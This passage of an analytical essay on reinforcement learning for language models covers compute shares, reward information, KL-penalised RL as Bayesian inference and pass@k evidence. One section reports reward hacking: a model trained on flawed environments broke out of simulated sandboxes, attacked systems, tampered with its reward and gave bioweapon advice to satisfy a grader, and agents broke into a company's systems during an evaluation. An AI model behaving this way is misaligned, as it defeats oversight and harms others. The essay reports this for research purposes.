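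For the largest closed models, the share is harder to determine. OpenAI's graph compares o3 with o1 but gives no absolute amount for either. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on RL and working quickly to raise the amount to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that until about September 2024 most language models used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. It cites an estimate that post-training could then grow tenfold every four months, and argues that this could not last much more than a year, because post-training would soon account for most of the budget.

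If that projection was right, RL's share of training at the largest companies is now comparable to pretraining's. Composer 1.5 fits the projection, but a company that starts from a modest base model can reach that share while training at a far smaller scale.

RL's share of compute may not keep growing either. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, finds in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers typically need 10,000 times more RL compute to match the improvement from letting a model use 100 times more compute when it answers. He expects such increases in RL compute to become impractical soon. Studies disagree on how best to divide a compute budget between pretraining and RL. Shen and colleagues, whose experiments included models with only 20 million parameters, conclude that RL should receive a larger share as the total budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited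 Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which pretraining always gets the largest share, and the best share for RL first rises with the budget and then falls.

RL's share of training compute also depends on whether it is measured in arithmetic or GPU hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because the model spends much of the time generating text. If pretraining ran at 25% of the chips' top speed and RL at 10%, both within their assumed ranges, an RL stage with a fifth of pretraining's arithmetic would need half as many GPU hours as pretraining. They also estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. Comparisons of final runs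 leave out the rest, which went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

*Olmo 3* gives theorists a better reason to take an interest in RL than any of these percentages. Its developers had to run post-training several times to find good settings for each base model, and they say this is because the theory of post-training, especially of RL, is less developed. Developers could immediately use a theory that predicted even a few of those settings.

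### What the compute buys

Even if RL took half of all training compute, it might not account for half of what a model learns, because that depends on how much information each kind of training supplies. Ord explains this in the essay on RL's inefficiency published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so unlikely events are more informative. If a model's response succeeds with probability *p*, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

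H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits. The maximum is 1 bit, at *p* = 1/2. When the model succeeds one time in ten, the average is 0.47 bits, and when it succeeds one time in a thousand, it is 0.011. A success in that last case would carry about 10 bits, but almost every attempt ends in a failure that was nearly certain beforehand.

In pretraining, every token of text gives the model a target to predict. Ord estimates that each token provides up to 16 bits of information at the start, when the model can rule out almost no possible next tokens, and about 3 bits for most of the process. Ten thousand tokens of text therefore provide about 30,000 bits. In reinforcement learning, a response of the same length that is marked right or wrong provides at most one bit, because the model wrote the tokens itself and learns only from the mark. If a task takes an agent a million tokens, the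 same amount of text would provide about three million times as much information.

The same calculation works for whole training runs. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 44 trillion bits at 3 bits per token. The 5.3 million rewards in R1-Zero's training carried at most 5.3 million bits. Whether RL used 2% or 20% as much compute as pretraining, it provided less than a hundred-thousandth as much information per unit of compute.

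Ord stresses that these numbers are upper limits, and a model may learn only part of the information in either source. Developers can raise the limit for RL by giving partial credit. The one-bit limit applies only to the reward. An agent that runs code or reads web pages also receives text from outside. The basic policy gradient never trains the agent to predict that text, but the text affects which actions the agent learns to repeat in which situations.

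A more fundamental reply is that a few bits can be enough if they are relevant to the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that most of the information in text has little to do with any particular task. A model learning to predict a correct solution also has to learn whether its writer preferred "so" or "therefore", whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer was right. The essay points out that RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, and that training a model to imitate its own successful responses works less well than RL, even though imitation supplies a target at every token.

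This explanation is not quite right, because with rewards of 1 and 0, the basic policy gradient also reinforces the incidental wording of a successful response, just as imitation does. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) gives a more convincing account. In RL, the model keeps writing new responses to the same problems. The effects of wording that is equally common in right and wrong answers cancel out over many samples, while the effects of features associated with success accumulate. A fixed set of worked solutions gives the model no way to separate those features from incidental wording.

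Their experiment shows how small a useful change can be. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7.6 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems, but allowed only 13 numbers, occupying 208 bits in total, to change. Each number set the strength of a fixed random adjustment to the model's weights. RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while training the model to imitate worked solutions raised it to 83%. With 120 adjustable numbers, RL reached 95% and imitation 84%.

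The size of the gain is uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Morris and colleagues cite another group's evaluation that gives the untrained model 88% on the same problems. The improvement is clearer across six mathematics tests, where training the 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when training every parameter. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems during pretraining, but Thinking Machines found a similar result with Llama-3.1-8B. In a run whose rewards carried at most 320,000 bits, training about 3 million added parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion.

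So neither compute nor information is a good measure of how much RL matters. Twenty bits are enough to choose one option out of a million, and if the options are ways of behaving that a pretrained model already contains, the choice could change almost everything a user sees. This argument also strengthens the case for studying pretraining, since a small change can only have a large effect if the network already holds most of what the new behaviour requires. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts this point, saying that RL works only on strong base models and could not teach a model language from scratch. It says this is why developers first add mid-training, which is further next-token prediction on text that resembles the intended tasks.

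### Reward hacking and the pauses of 2026

Ord expected RL to make models better at the tasks developers chose to train them on but to add little elsewhere, because RL provides too few bits of information to teach broad knowledge. However, a tendency to pursue high scores by any available means would take far fewer bits to learn than a subject like chemistry, and it could show up in almost any task. Experience at the two leading companies suggests that RL can instil such a tendency.

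In RL, a model practises in environments, each with a task, tools the model may use and a way of scoring the result. Faulty scoring leads to reward hacking, where the model gains reward in a way the designer did not intend. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a direct test of how reward hacking affects a model. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its real RL environments in which models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible.

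The company then tested this model in simulated scenarios, some based on recent security incidents, with another language model supplying the results of its actions. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox, the enclosed system meant to contain it, and attack other simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own reward function, and would give advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. Both the same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

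The comparison with the earlier version shows that the extra training caused the change. The public models are a rougher but useful control, because they had also gone through RL, in environments that Anthropic had tried to screen. Their better behaviour suggests that faults in the environments, rather than RL in general, caused the bad behaviour. But this is one company's test of its own models, in simulations, after training on environments chosen for their faults.

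Milder versions have appeared in ordinary training. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of RL on its model Mythos Preview, partly because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had learned to do this in environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer. In April the company stopped changing its production RL environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

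OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted RL in particular that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that this run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still being held back. Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and resumed most of its RL by the end of August. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had pointed to their RL environments as a source of the problem.

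The pauses are weaker evidence than the experiment. The summer's incidents happened during evaluations, and OpenAI also restricted other work in which models could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI had ranked RL on its most advanced models among its riskiest activities because these runs can give highly capable models access to tools and networks. That is a reason to contain a model while it trains, regardless of how RL affects its goals. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment, or even of these incidents.

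Many policies earn full reward in an environment with a faulty scorer. One might exploit that particular fault and otherwise behave well, while another might cheat wherever cheating raises its score. In the experiment with 80 environments, Anthropic's model behaved more like the second, and the rewards alone do not explain why RL selected that behavior. Researchers already use SLT to study a similar question about pretraining. The work on personas suggests another explanation, that RL made the model more likely to act like the rule-breakers in its pretraining text. Deciding between these explanations would require studying models as RL changes them.

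A theory that predicted which faults in training environments generalise badly would help reviewers decide where to look first. A sceptic could answer that developers need better environments more than they need theory, and Anthropic's screening does seem to have helped. But by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some faults will still get through.

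### Goals, planning and regret

The argument from subject matter is that success in RL depends on the consequences of the model's own choices, whereas the pretraining loss compares the model's probabilities with a token that somebody else wrote. Suppose an agent can take one point now, or nothing now and three points at the next step. The policy that waits has lower regret, and choosing it is planning in its simplest form. The next-token loss does not compare possible futures in this way.

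Theories of agents begin with this comparison. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, works on what she calls the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that alignment methods could be based on. In such a theory, an agent performs well, roughly speaking, if it achieves low regret in every environment in some large class without knowing in advance which one it is in.

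Acting makes this much harder than predicting. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors and can never come back. In one world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the right door leads to no reward. In the other world, the rewards are reversed. An agent that picks the left door with probability *q* has an average regret per step of 1 − *q* in the first world and *q* in the second. One of these is always at least 1/2, however long the agent learns. Kosoy calls irreversible mistakes like this traps, and has studied letting the agent hand dangerous decisions to an advisor as one remedy. A passive predictor does not have this problem, because a bad guess about one token does not change the text that follows.

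Agents and predictors differ less sharply than this suggests. People write with goals in mind, so a model that predicts their writing well needs some representation of what they are trying to do, and a pretrained model can already produce a plan when the text requires one. Low regret also does not prove that a policy has a goal, since a policy can reach zero regret in a fixed maze by repeating a memorised series of turns, with no representation of the exit.

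Regret also depends on the reward someone has specified. A model that perfectly exploits a faulty scorer has zero regret under that scorer, even though its designer would consider the result a failure. To describe that failure, a theorist needs a second reward, the intended one, which may never have been precisely defined. A theory built on regret can express this problem but does not solve it by itself.

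Kosoy also does not think that SLT researchers have chosen the wrong subject. She considers Timaeus's agenda one of the most interesting in alignment because it applies a powerful mathematical tool directly to deep learning and balances theory and experiment. One reservation is that she is not convinced phase transitions should be central. She would give more weight to generalisation, the way a network behaves beyond the data it trained on, because alignment methods will have to work in new circumstances. If the theory turned out to be universal, it might also help researchers infer people's values from their behaviour, since people are learners too.

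She has two other reservations about SLT. It doesn't yet connect Bayesian learning to SGD, or to some other procedure that a real system could carry out, and it doesn't explain what sets transformers and other successful architectures apart from arbitrary singular models. If it did both, she thinks, SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning.

Moving to RL would not supply either piece, so Kosoy's criticism is not a reason to leave pretraining. But it suggests that anyone who applies SLT to RL should not only look for stages in a policy's training but also try to predict how the policy will behave in environments it has never trained in.

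## The case for extending one theory to both stages

Theorists would not have to choose between pretraining and RL if one theory covered both. The best reason to think one could is a short derivation showing that, when developers add a KL penalty to the reward, the optimal policy is a Bayesian update of the pretrained model, with the reward serving as evidence. SLT is already a theory of Bayesian learning, and computational mechanics describes a predictor's Bayesian beliefs, so RL in this form seems much closer to what both theories already study.

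### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, made this argument for language models. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the reference model gives to a response *x*, *q*(*x*) the probability that the policy gives it, and *r*(*x*) its reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*q*, *p*) is the average of log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)) over responses drawn from *q*. It is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. RL with a penalty of strength *b* tries to maximise

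average reward under q − b × KL(q, p)

To find the maximum, define a target distribution

t(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/b) / Z

where *Z* is the sum of *p*(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/*b*) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*x*) = *b* log *t*(*x*) − *b* log *p*(*x*) + *b* log *Z*. Substituting this for the reward cancels the terms in *p* and leaves

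b log Z − b × KL(q, t)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only if *q* equals *t*, so *t* is the single best policy.

Suppose there are two possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1. At *b* = 0.5, the second response's weight grows by a factor of exp(2), or 7.39, to 0.739, while the first stays at 0.9. Dividing by the total gives the second response a probability of about 0.45. At *b* = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability rises above 0.999. A response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. At *b* = 0.5, the policy doesn't shift entirely to the second response because doing so would earn a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.5 × log 10, or 1.15, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged.

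The target has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(*r*(*x*)/*b*) as the likelihood. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. When *b* = 1, the best policy is exactly the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive.

They also argue that RL is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, even if the reward is perfect. They cite work on translation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made the output less fluent or less varied. Another method, which moves a model towards a target distribution but isn't equivalent to RL, performed about as well as RL with the penalty. They therefore conclude that penalised RL succeeds because it matches a distribution.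 This is more convincing for dialogue, where variety matters, than for a mathematics problem with one right answer. However, they note that a model that keeps a full distribution can also express its uncertainty.

Pretraining also minimises a KL divergence, but with the arguments in the opposite order, KL(data, model) instead of KL(model, target). The order matters when a network can't match its target exactly. In pretraining, the penalty is largest when the model gives a low probability to something the text contains, whereas in penalised RL it is largest when the model produces something the target makes unlikely. Apart from this, the two stages have the same form. Pretraining attracts theorists because they know its best solution in advance. In a small artificial world, they could know RL's too, by calculating the target from the reference model and the reward before RL begins.

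### Luck and ignorance

This approach, now usually called control as inference, predates language models. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Sergey Levine (2018) reviews earlier versions by Todorov, Ziebart, Kappen, Toussaint and others. The method gives each step a yes-or-no variable for whether the step was optimal, and sets the probability of "yes" to exp(reward), with all rewards at or below zero. It then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions the agent probably took. Each trajectory's probability is then proportional to its probability under the rules of the environment multiplied by the exponential of its total reward.

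This works exactly when the environment is deterministic. When chance plays a part, the plain version takes too many risks. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of −2, while a gamble gives 0 one time in five and −3 otherwise, or −2.4 on average. If both actions start out equally likely, the plain version chooses the gamble 64% of the time, because assuming a good outcome raises the calculated probability of good luck as well as good choices. Levine corrects this with variational inference, adjusting only the policy and keeping the environment's probabilities fixed. The corrected version chooses the gamble 40% of the time.

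*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the KL result for an agent's whole trajectories, but the proof assumes that the policy can match the target exactly. If the environment is random, the target may include lucky outcomes more often than the environment produces them, and then no policy can match it. A language model that only writes text avoids this problem because each token it chooses is added to the text so far, but an agent that browses the web or runs code may face it.

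*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) raises the more basic objection that control as inference mishandles what the agent doesn't know. In its example, one action always gives a reward of 1. A second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent doesn't know which. All the others give slightly less than 1. A sensible agent tries the second action once and then knows which action is best. But at even odds the second action's expected reward is 0, so control as inference gives it a low probability. With 100 actions and *b* = 1, the agent would try it about once in 270 rounds. The chance that this action is the best one is 1/2, so the "posterior" over actions is far from the agent's actual uncertainty about which is best.

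O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that such methods perform well when exploration isn't the main difficulty, and they describe a modification that fixes the fault. The KL formula still describes the best policy for a known reward. But their objection means that theorists who call RL a form of inference still have to explain how an agent finds out what earns reward.

### From the optimum to the training run

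A policy can take a very long time to approach an excellent target. If a correct response has a reference probability of one in a thousand and earns a reward of 1, while all other responses earn 0, the formula gives it a target probability of 96% at *b* = 0.1. But a model that makes eight attempts per batch would take about 125 batches on average to produce that response for the first time.

The course of training also matters when several responses earn the same reward. Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly 10% of the time, cheats 1% of the time and fails otherwise, and a faulty scorer gives honest solutions and cheats the full reward of 1. The penalised optimum multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays at ten to one. At *b* = 0.1, failures almost vanish and cheating rises to 9%. If honest solutions earned only 0.8, cheating would rise to 42%.

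Without the penalty, every mixture of honest solutions and cheats is equally good, and the learning process determines which one the model reaches. In a toy policy with one adjustable score for each kind of response, the average policy gradient raises the more common of two equally rewarded responses faster. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, cheating has fallen to about 0.4%. That is less than a twentieth of the rate at the penalised optimum, with the same reward and starting model. A real network could reach a different mixture because its responses share parameters.

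So it matters whether developers use the penalty, and they don't always need it to keep the policy near the reference model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often made little difference compared with stopping the run at a chosen KL divergence. It cites a finding that the penalty raised the measured reward at a given divergence but not the true reward it was meant to represent. It also notes that PPO, a standard RL algorithm, already has a term that limits each update. These findings come from training on human preferences in the early 2020s and may not hold for the long runs that produce reasoning models. Even if they do, stopping early doesn't guarantee that the policy lies on the path the formula describes, since many policies have the same divergence.

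Real training runs may pass close to this optimum. Bai and colleagues found that expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, a result that Korbak and colleagues list as unexplained. The formula for the optimum gives this relation for small updates. If σ² is the variance of the reward under the reference model and the KL penalty coefficient *b* is large, the reward rises by about σ²/*b* and the divergence is about σ²/(2*b*²), so the gain is about σ√(2KL). However, this derivation compares the optima for different penalties, while Bai and colleagues followed training over time, so it doesn't explain why a single run would pass near a series of these optima.

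Developers may also change the target during training. If the reward changes from *r*₁ to *r*₂ and the reference model stays the same, the final optimum depends on *r*₂ but not *r*₁. If the developer makes the current policy the new reference model, the optimum depends on *r*₁ + *r*₂, so the rewards add up as evidence would. Resetting the reference model weakens the penalty even when the reward stays fixed. In the example with two responses, five full rounds at *b* = 0.5 give the same result as one round at *b* = 0.1, so the second response goes from 0.45 after the first round to above 0.999 after the fifth. If the reward depends on what the policy does, for instance because other agents adapt to the policy, there may be no single optimum.

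The most serious limitation is that the formula contains no parameters. It specifies the best response to each training prompt but not to other prompts. Yet the change that Anthropic saw after training on 80 faulty environments also appeared in scenarios outside them. Explaining that requires a theory of how the network's parameters link one situation to another. SLT is meant to be such a theory, but its posterior is a distribution over parameters, while Korbak's is over responses. The algebra therefore suggests that SLT might extend to RL but does not provide the extension. Elliott and colleagues had to prove a separate theorem about a generalised posterior, a distribution that weights each setting of the policy's parameters by the exponential of minus its estimated regret, times a prior. They tested it in a small grid world, a simulated environment in which an agent moves between squares,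 and left the RL training of language models to future work.

### What Timaeus and Resolution have chosen

In *Embryology of AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Murfet gave a reason for wanting a single theory. If researchers find circuits in a pretrained model and the model is then trained further with RL, it is unclear how the earlier findings relate to the new model. He had put this to Chris Olah, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, and Olah replied that later training probably reuses existing circuits for new purposes. Murfet thought the evidence fitted that answer, but said that checking case by case does not give the high assurance he hoped for from a mathematical foundation.

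Timaeus began to include RL in its plans in 2026, though as a fairly small part of them. Its *Research scientist and research engineer roles*, which closed on 24 January, listed two current research areas, neither of which was RL. An advertisement that closed on 30 April kept those two as the primary programmes and listed the extension of SLT to RL among several topics in basic research.

One of these, spectroscopy, looks for structure inside a network by measuring susceptibilities, meaning how much some measured property of the network responds to small changes in its training data. The other, patterning, reverses the calculation to find changes in the data that would produce a desired structure. In pretraining, a developer can apply the result directly by giving some texts more weight. In RL the model generates its own data, so the developer would have to change the data indirectly, by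 choosing tasks or rewards.

Timaeus also studies how to correct biases in reward models, the networks that many developers train to predict people's preferences and then use to score responses. A reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, so the existing theory applies to it fairly well. RL cannot exploit a fault that has been removed from the reward model, so theorists can help improve RL in this way before they have a theory of it.

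Timaeus's leaders then joined researchers from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to found Resolution, a non-profit that aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, leads the research, and Murfet is among the founders. They launched it as Sequent and renamed it two weeks later because, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, a start-up was already using that name.

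Resolution's only funder for now is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that awarded it a $160 million grant. The base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems that can help with research and on small and medium-scale experiments, but it rules out large training runs. It can therefore test a theory of RL on smaller models, but will need a company's cooperation to test one at the largest scale.

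Resolution's founders don't expect SLT to be enough. They write in their announcement that it might show when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour most (the "knobs"), but not what that behaviour should be (the settings). They hope to get the settings from scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising a model on work that people can't easily judge themselves. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner.

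For this plan, the founders want to use learning theory to work out which strategies training can reach. Game theory may show that honest argument is the best strategy in a debate, but that doesn't help if training never reaches it. The question is about RL because each debater's reward depends on what it argues and how its opponent replies. It is also a hard case for the KL formula, since each debater's target changes as the other learns.

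The possible research areas also include computational mechanics, game theory, the study of personas, and heuristic arguments, which are attempts to estimate a model's behaviour without a full proof. Research directors will have considerable freedom within their own areas. Resolution has since added a team for agent foundations, the theory of what agents and goals are. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen, one of its members, writes that joining doesn't mean endorsing everything else at Resolution and that he expects some disagreement about priorities. He also thinks that most safety research, including his own, is unlikely to help much if superintelligence comes soon. So the grant supports theory in general, and extending SLT to RL is one part of it.

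### Irving's argument for theory

Irving gave his reasons for the bet in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The companies' evidence about alignment comes from models that people can still supervise. He expects things to change once models surpass people, and all of today's data comes from before that change. Researchers can learn about that future by training the most advanced models they can, by designing small experiments around a problem they expect to meet later, or by reasoning about a mathematical model of a superintelligent system. He thinks companies do a lot of the first and hardly any theory.

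Irving supports this with cases where good behaviour failed to carry over. Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind around 2022, had learned to avoid racism when answering factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems. A Go program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses and then loses badly to a stronger one. He sees a similar danger in any reward that a model has become capable enough to exploit.

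Irving also thinks AI systems can speed up theory more easily than they can speed up experiments, because a proof can be checked. But checking a proof doesn't show that its assumptions describe a real neural network, and choosing good assumptions is one of the hardest parts of the work. Resolution's founders concede that their theories will be toy theories and that even a formal proof will always leave room for further tests.

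One of Irving's own examples shows how much theory can depend on experiments. In a debate, a dishonest side may offer an argument so complicated that neither debater can find the flaw in it, and the judge may accept it because no one rebuts it. Irving says this problem is easy to model mathematically but still has no good solution. But Beth Barnes found it at OpenAI by having people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She had already fixed several other flaws in the rules by running debates, seeing what went wrong and trying again. A theory of RL may also need a cheap experiment that researchers can repeat many times to find out which assumptions fail.

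## How much of a finished model reinforcement learning makes

If RL only selects among abilities that pretraining has formed, a theory of pretraining keeps most of its relevance. Discussions of this often fail to separate whether RL adds abilities, whether it changes the network's internal structure, and whether it changes what the model tends to do. Most experiments test whether RL adds abilities, and their results depend on how many attempts the model gets and whether it answers in one turn or acts over several.

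### Measuring new ability

A model's accuracy can rise from 30% to 60% because it has learned to solve more problems, or because it now reliably solves problems that it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems in a test. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then for that problem

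pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The reference model solves the first in 30% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, the model solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Reference model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | Almost 100% | 50% |

With one attempt, the RL-trained model is almost three times as accurate as the reference model, but the reference model overtakes it at seven attempts. RL has improved the model's selection here, but the model has also lost an ability. If RL had taught the model to solve problems that the reference model never solves, the RL-trained model would still be ahead at 256 attempts.

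"Never" can't be literal, however, because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability. As *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, it would therefore solve every problem with unlimited attempts. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts, which makes its pass@256 about 0.03%. The KL-penalised optimum only rescales the reference model's probabilities, but with a reward of 1 for success and *b* = 0.1, it would raise the success rate to about 2% and pass@256 to over 99%. A gain at large *k* therefore shows that RL has made some problems solvable in a practical number of attempts, but not that it created the ability to solve them from nothing.

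### Where the reference model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On a mathematics test called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version. In the researchers' own training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

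A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a problem might reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, these were problems that a model solved in under 5% of its attempts. The reference model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model to 23 of 25. Guessing mattered somewhat more on a harder competition test, but it doesn't explain the main result.

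Six RL algorithms gave similar results. When the RL-trained model's output was made as random as the reference model's, only part of the lost coverage returned. Adding a small KL penalty left accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much worse. This is odd, because the optimum of the penalised objective gives some probability to every correct response that the reference model can produce. The result suggests that real training can end far from that optimum. Imitating a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every *k*, so the smaller networks could learn abilities that RL had not given them.

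Later work on single-response tasks has found the same pattern. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems on which a small model's most probable answer was wrong before RL and right afterwards. The reference model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar result for factual questions. The advantage from RL was clear at up to 64 attempts but had narrowed by 256, and RL had mostly made it easier to retrieve facts the model already stored. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report on a 200-step run, accuracy rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, but such a small drop in a single run is weak evidence.

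These results favour staying with pretraining. A theorist who could describe everything a pretrained model might do in 256 attempts would have described nearly everything that RL brought out in these experiments, but could not tell from that description which abilities RL would strengthen and which the model would lose.

### Exceptions

Other methods of RL have produced small gains even at large *k*. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) chose training problems near the limit of the model's current ability. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, one model's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 60.4%, and its pass@256 rose from 95.4% to 96.2%, a gain of four problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* changed the training objective. After 1,000 steps, a model trained with the new objective solved three problems that neither the reference model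 nor a model trained with GRPO could solve. GRPO is a common policy gradient method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

Longer training may also matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that a short run mainly taught the model to format its answers correctly. When the run continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% under lenient marking, which ignores format. Reasoning performance therefore improved, but without pass@k results for the longer run, the model may only have become more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

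*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to models saved partway through pretraining and improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, though 32 attempts is well below the number at which some of Yue's reference models caught up with the RL-trained ones. Whether RL added abilities depended on the other training that came before it. The saved model's own pass@k also predicted how well RL would work, which gives some support to the case for studying pretraining.

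### Experiments that control both stages

Nobody knows exactly what the pretraining data of ordinary language models covered. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that took two to ten operations, then ran RL on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

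On problems of the lengths seen in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, partly because the pretrained model's pass@128 was already close to the maximum. On problems of 11 to 20 operations, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when it trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could occasionally solve. Training on problems that were already easy or far too hard worked less well. Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the conflicting results, because studies of standard mathematics and code test RL on subjects that pretraining covers heavily.

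Another experiment varied how often pretraining included a second setting for the problems, such as schools instead of zoos. In pretraining, this setting appeared only in the simplest problems, which had two operations. RL then trained the model on both settings with up to 20 operations. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, RL failed to extend the model's skills to it. At 1%, RL succeeded even on the hardest problems.

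RL turned a small amount of knowledge into the ability to solve long problems, but only when pretraining had supplied that knowledge. This result is probably the best evidence for extending one theory to both stages. A theory of either stage alone could not predict where between 0.1% and 1% the change occurs.

Other experiments suggest that RL mostly builds new combinations of old skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The study represented each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. RL-trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training and produced trees of shapes they had not seen. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and some lopsided shapes remained difficult. In *Composition-RL*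 (2026), RL on problems made by joining two others also helped with problems made by joining three. A model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of these three-part problems, compared with 40% after ordinary RL.

RL does not always teach a model to combine its skills, however. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on separate mathematical skills, then tested them on problems that needed several. RL often greatly improved the separate skills, but it did not improve accuracy on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. In most cases, accuracy stayed near zero on problems that required a new kind of strategy.

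### Tasks with many turns

Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might add more when a model interacts with an environment over several turns. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small collection of documents. Their hardest questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then finding that director's nationality. With 64 attempts of up to five rounds each, the reference model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the RL-trained model solved 81. On a single attempt, the RL-trained model was slightly worse, at 33.5% against 36.3%. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, in which RL-trained models did better on a single attempt and worse over many.

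Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL enlarged what the agent could do, but a net gain of four questions is weak evidence for this. The agent gained five questions and lost one. If each of those six changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time. On mathematics problems without the search tool, it gained three and lost three. The evidence that RL did better than imitation is stronger. A model trained to imitate expert solutions to the same training problems solved 73 of the test questions. The RL-trained model solved all but one of those 73, plus nine others.

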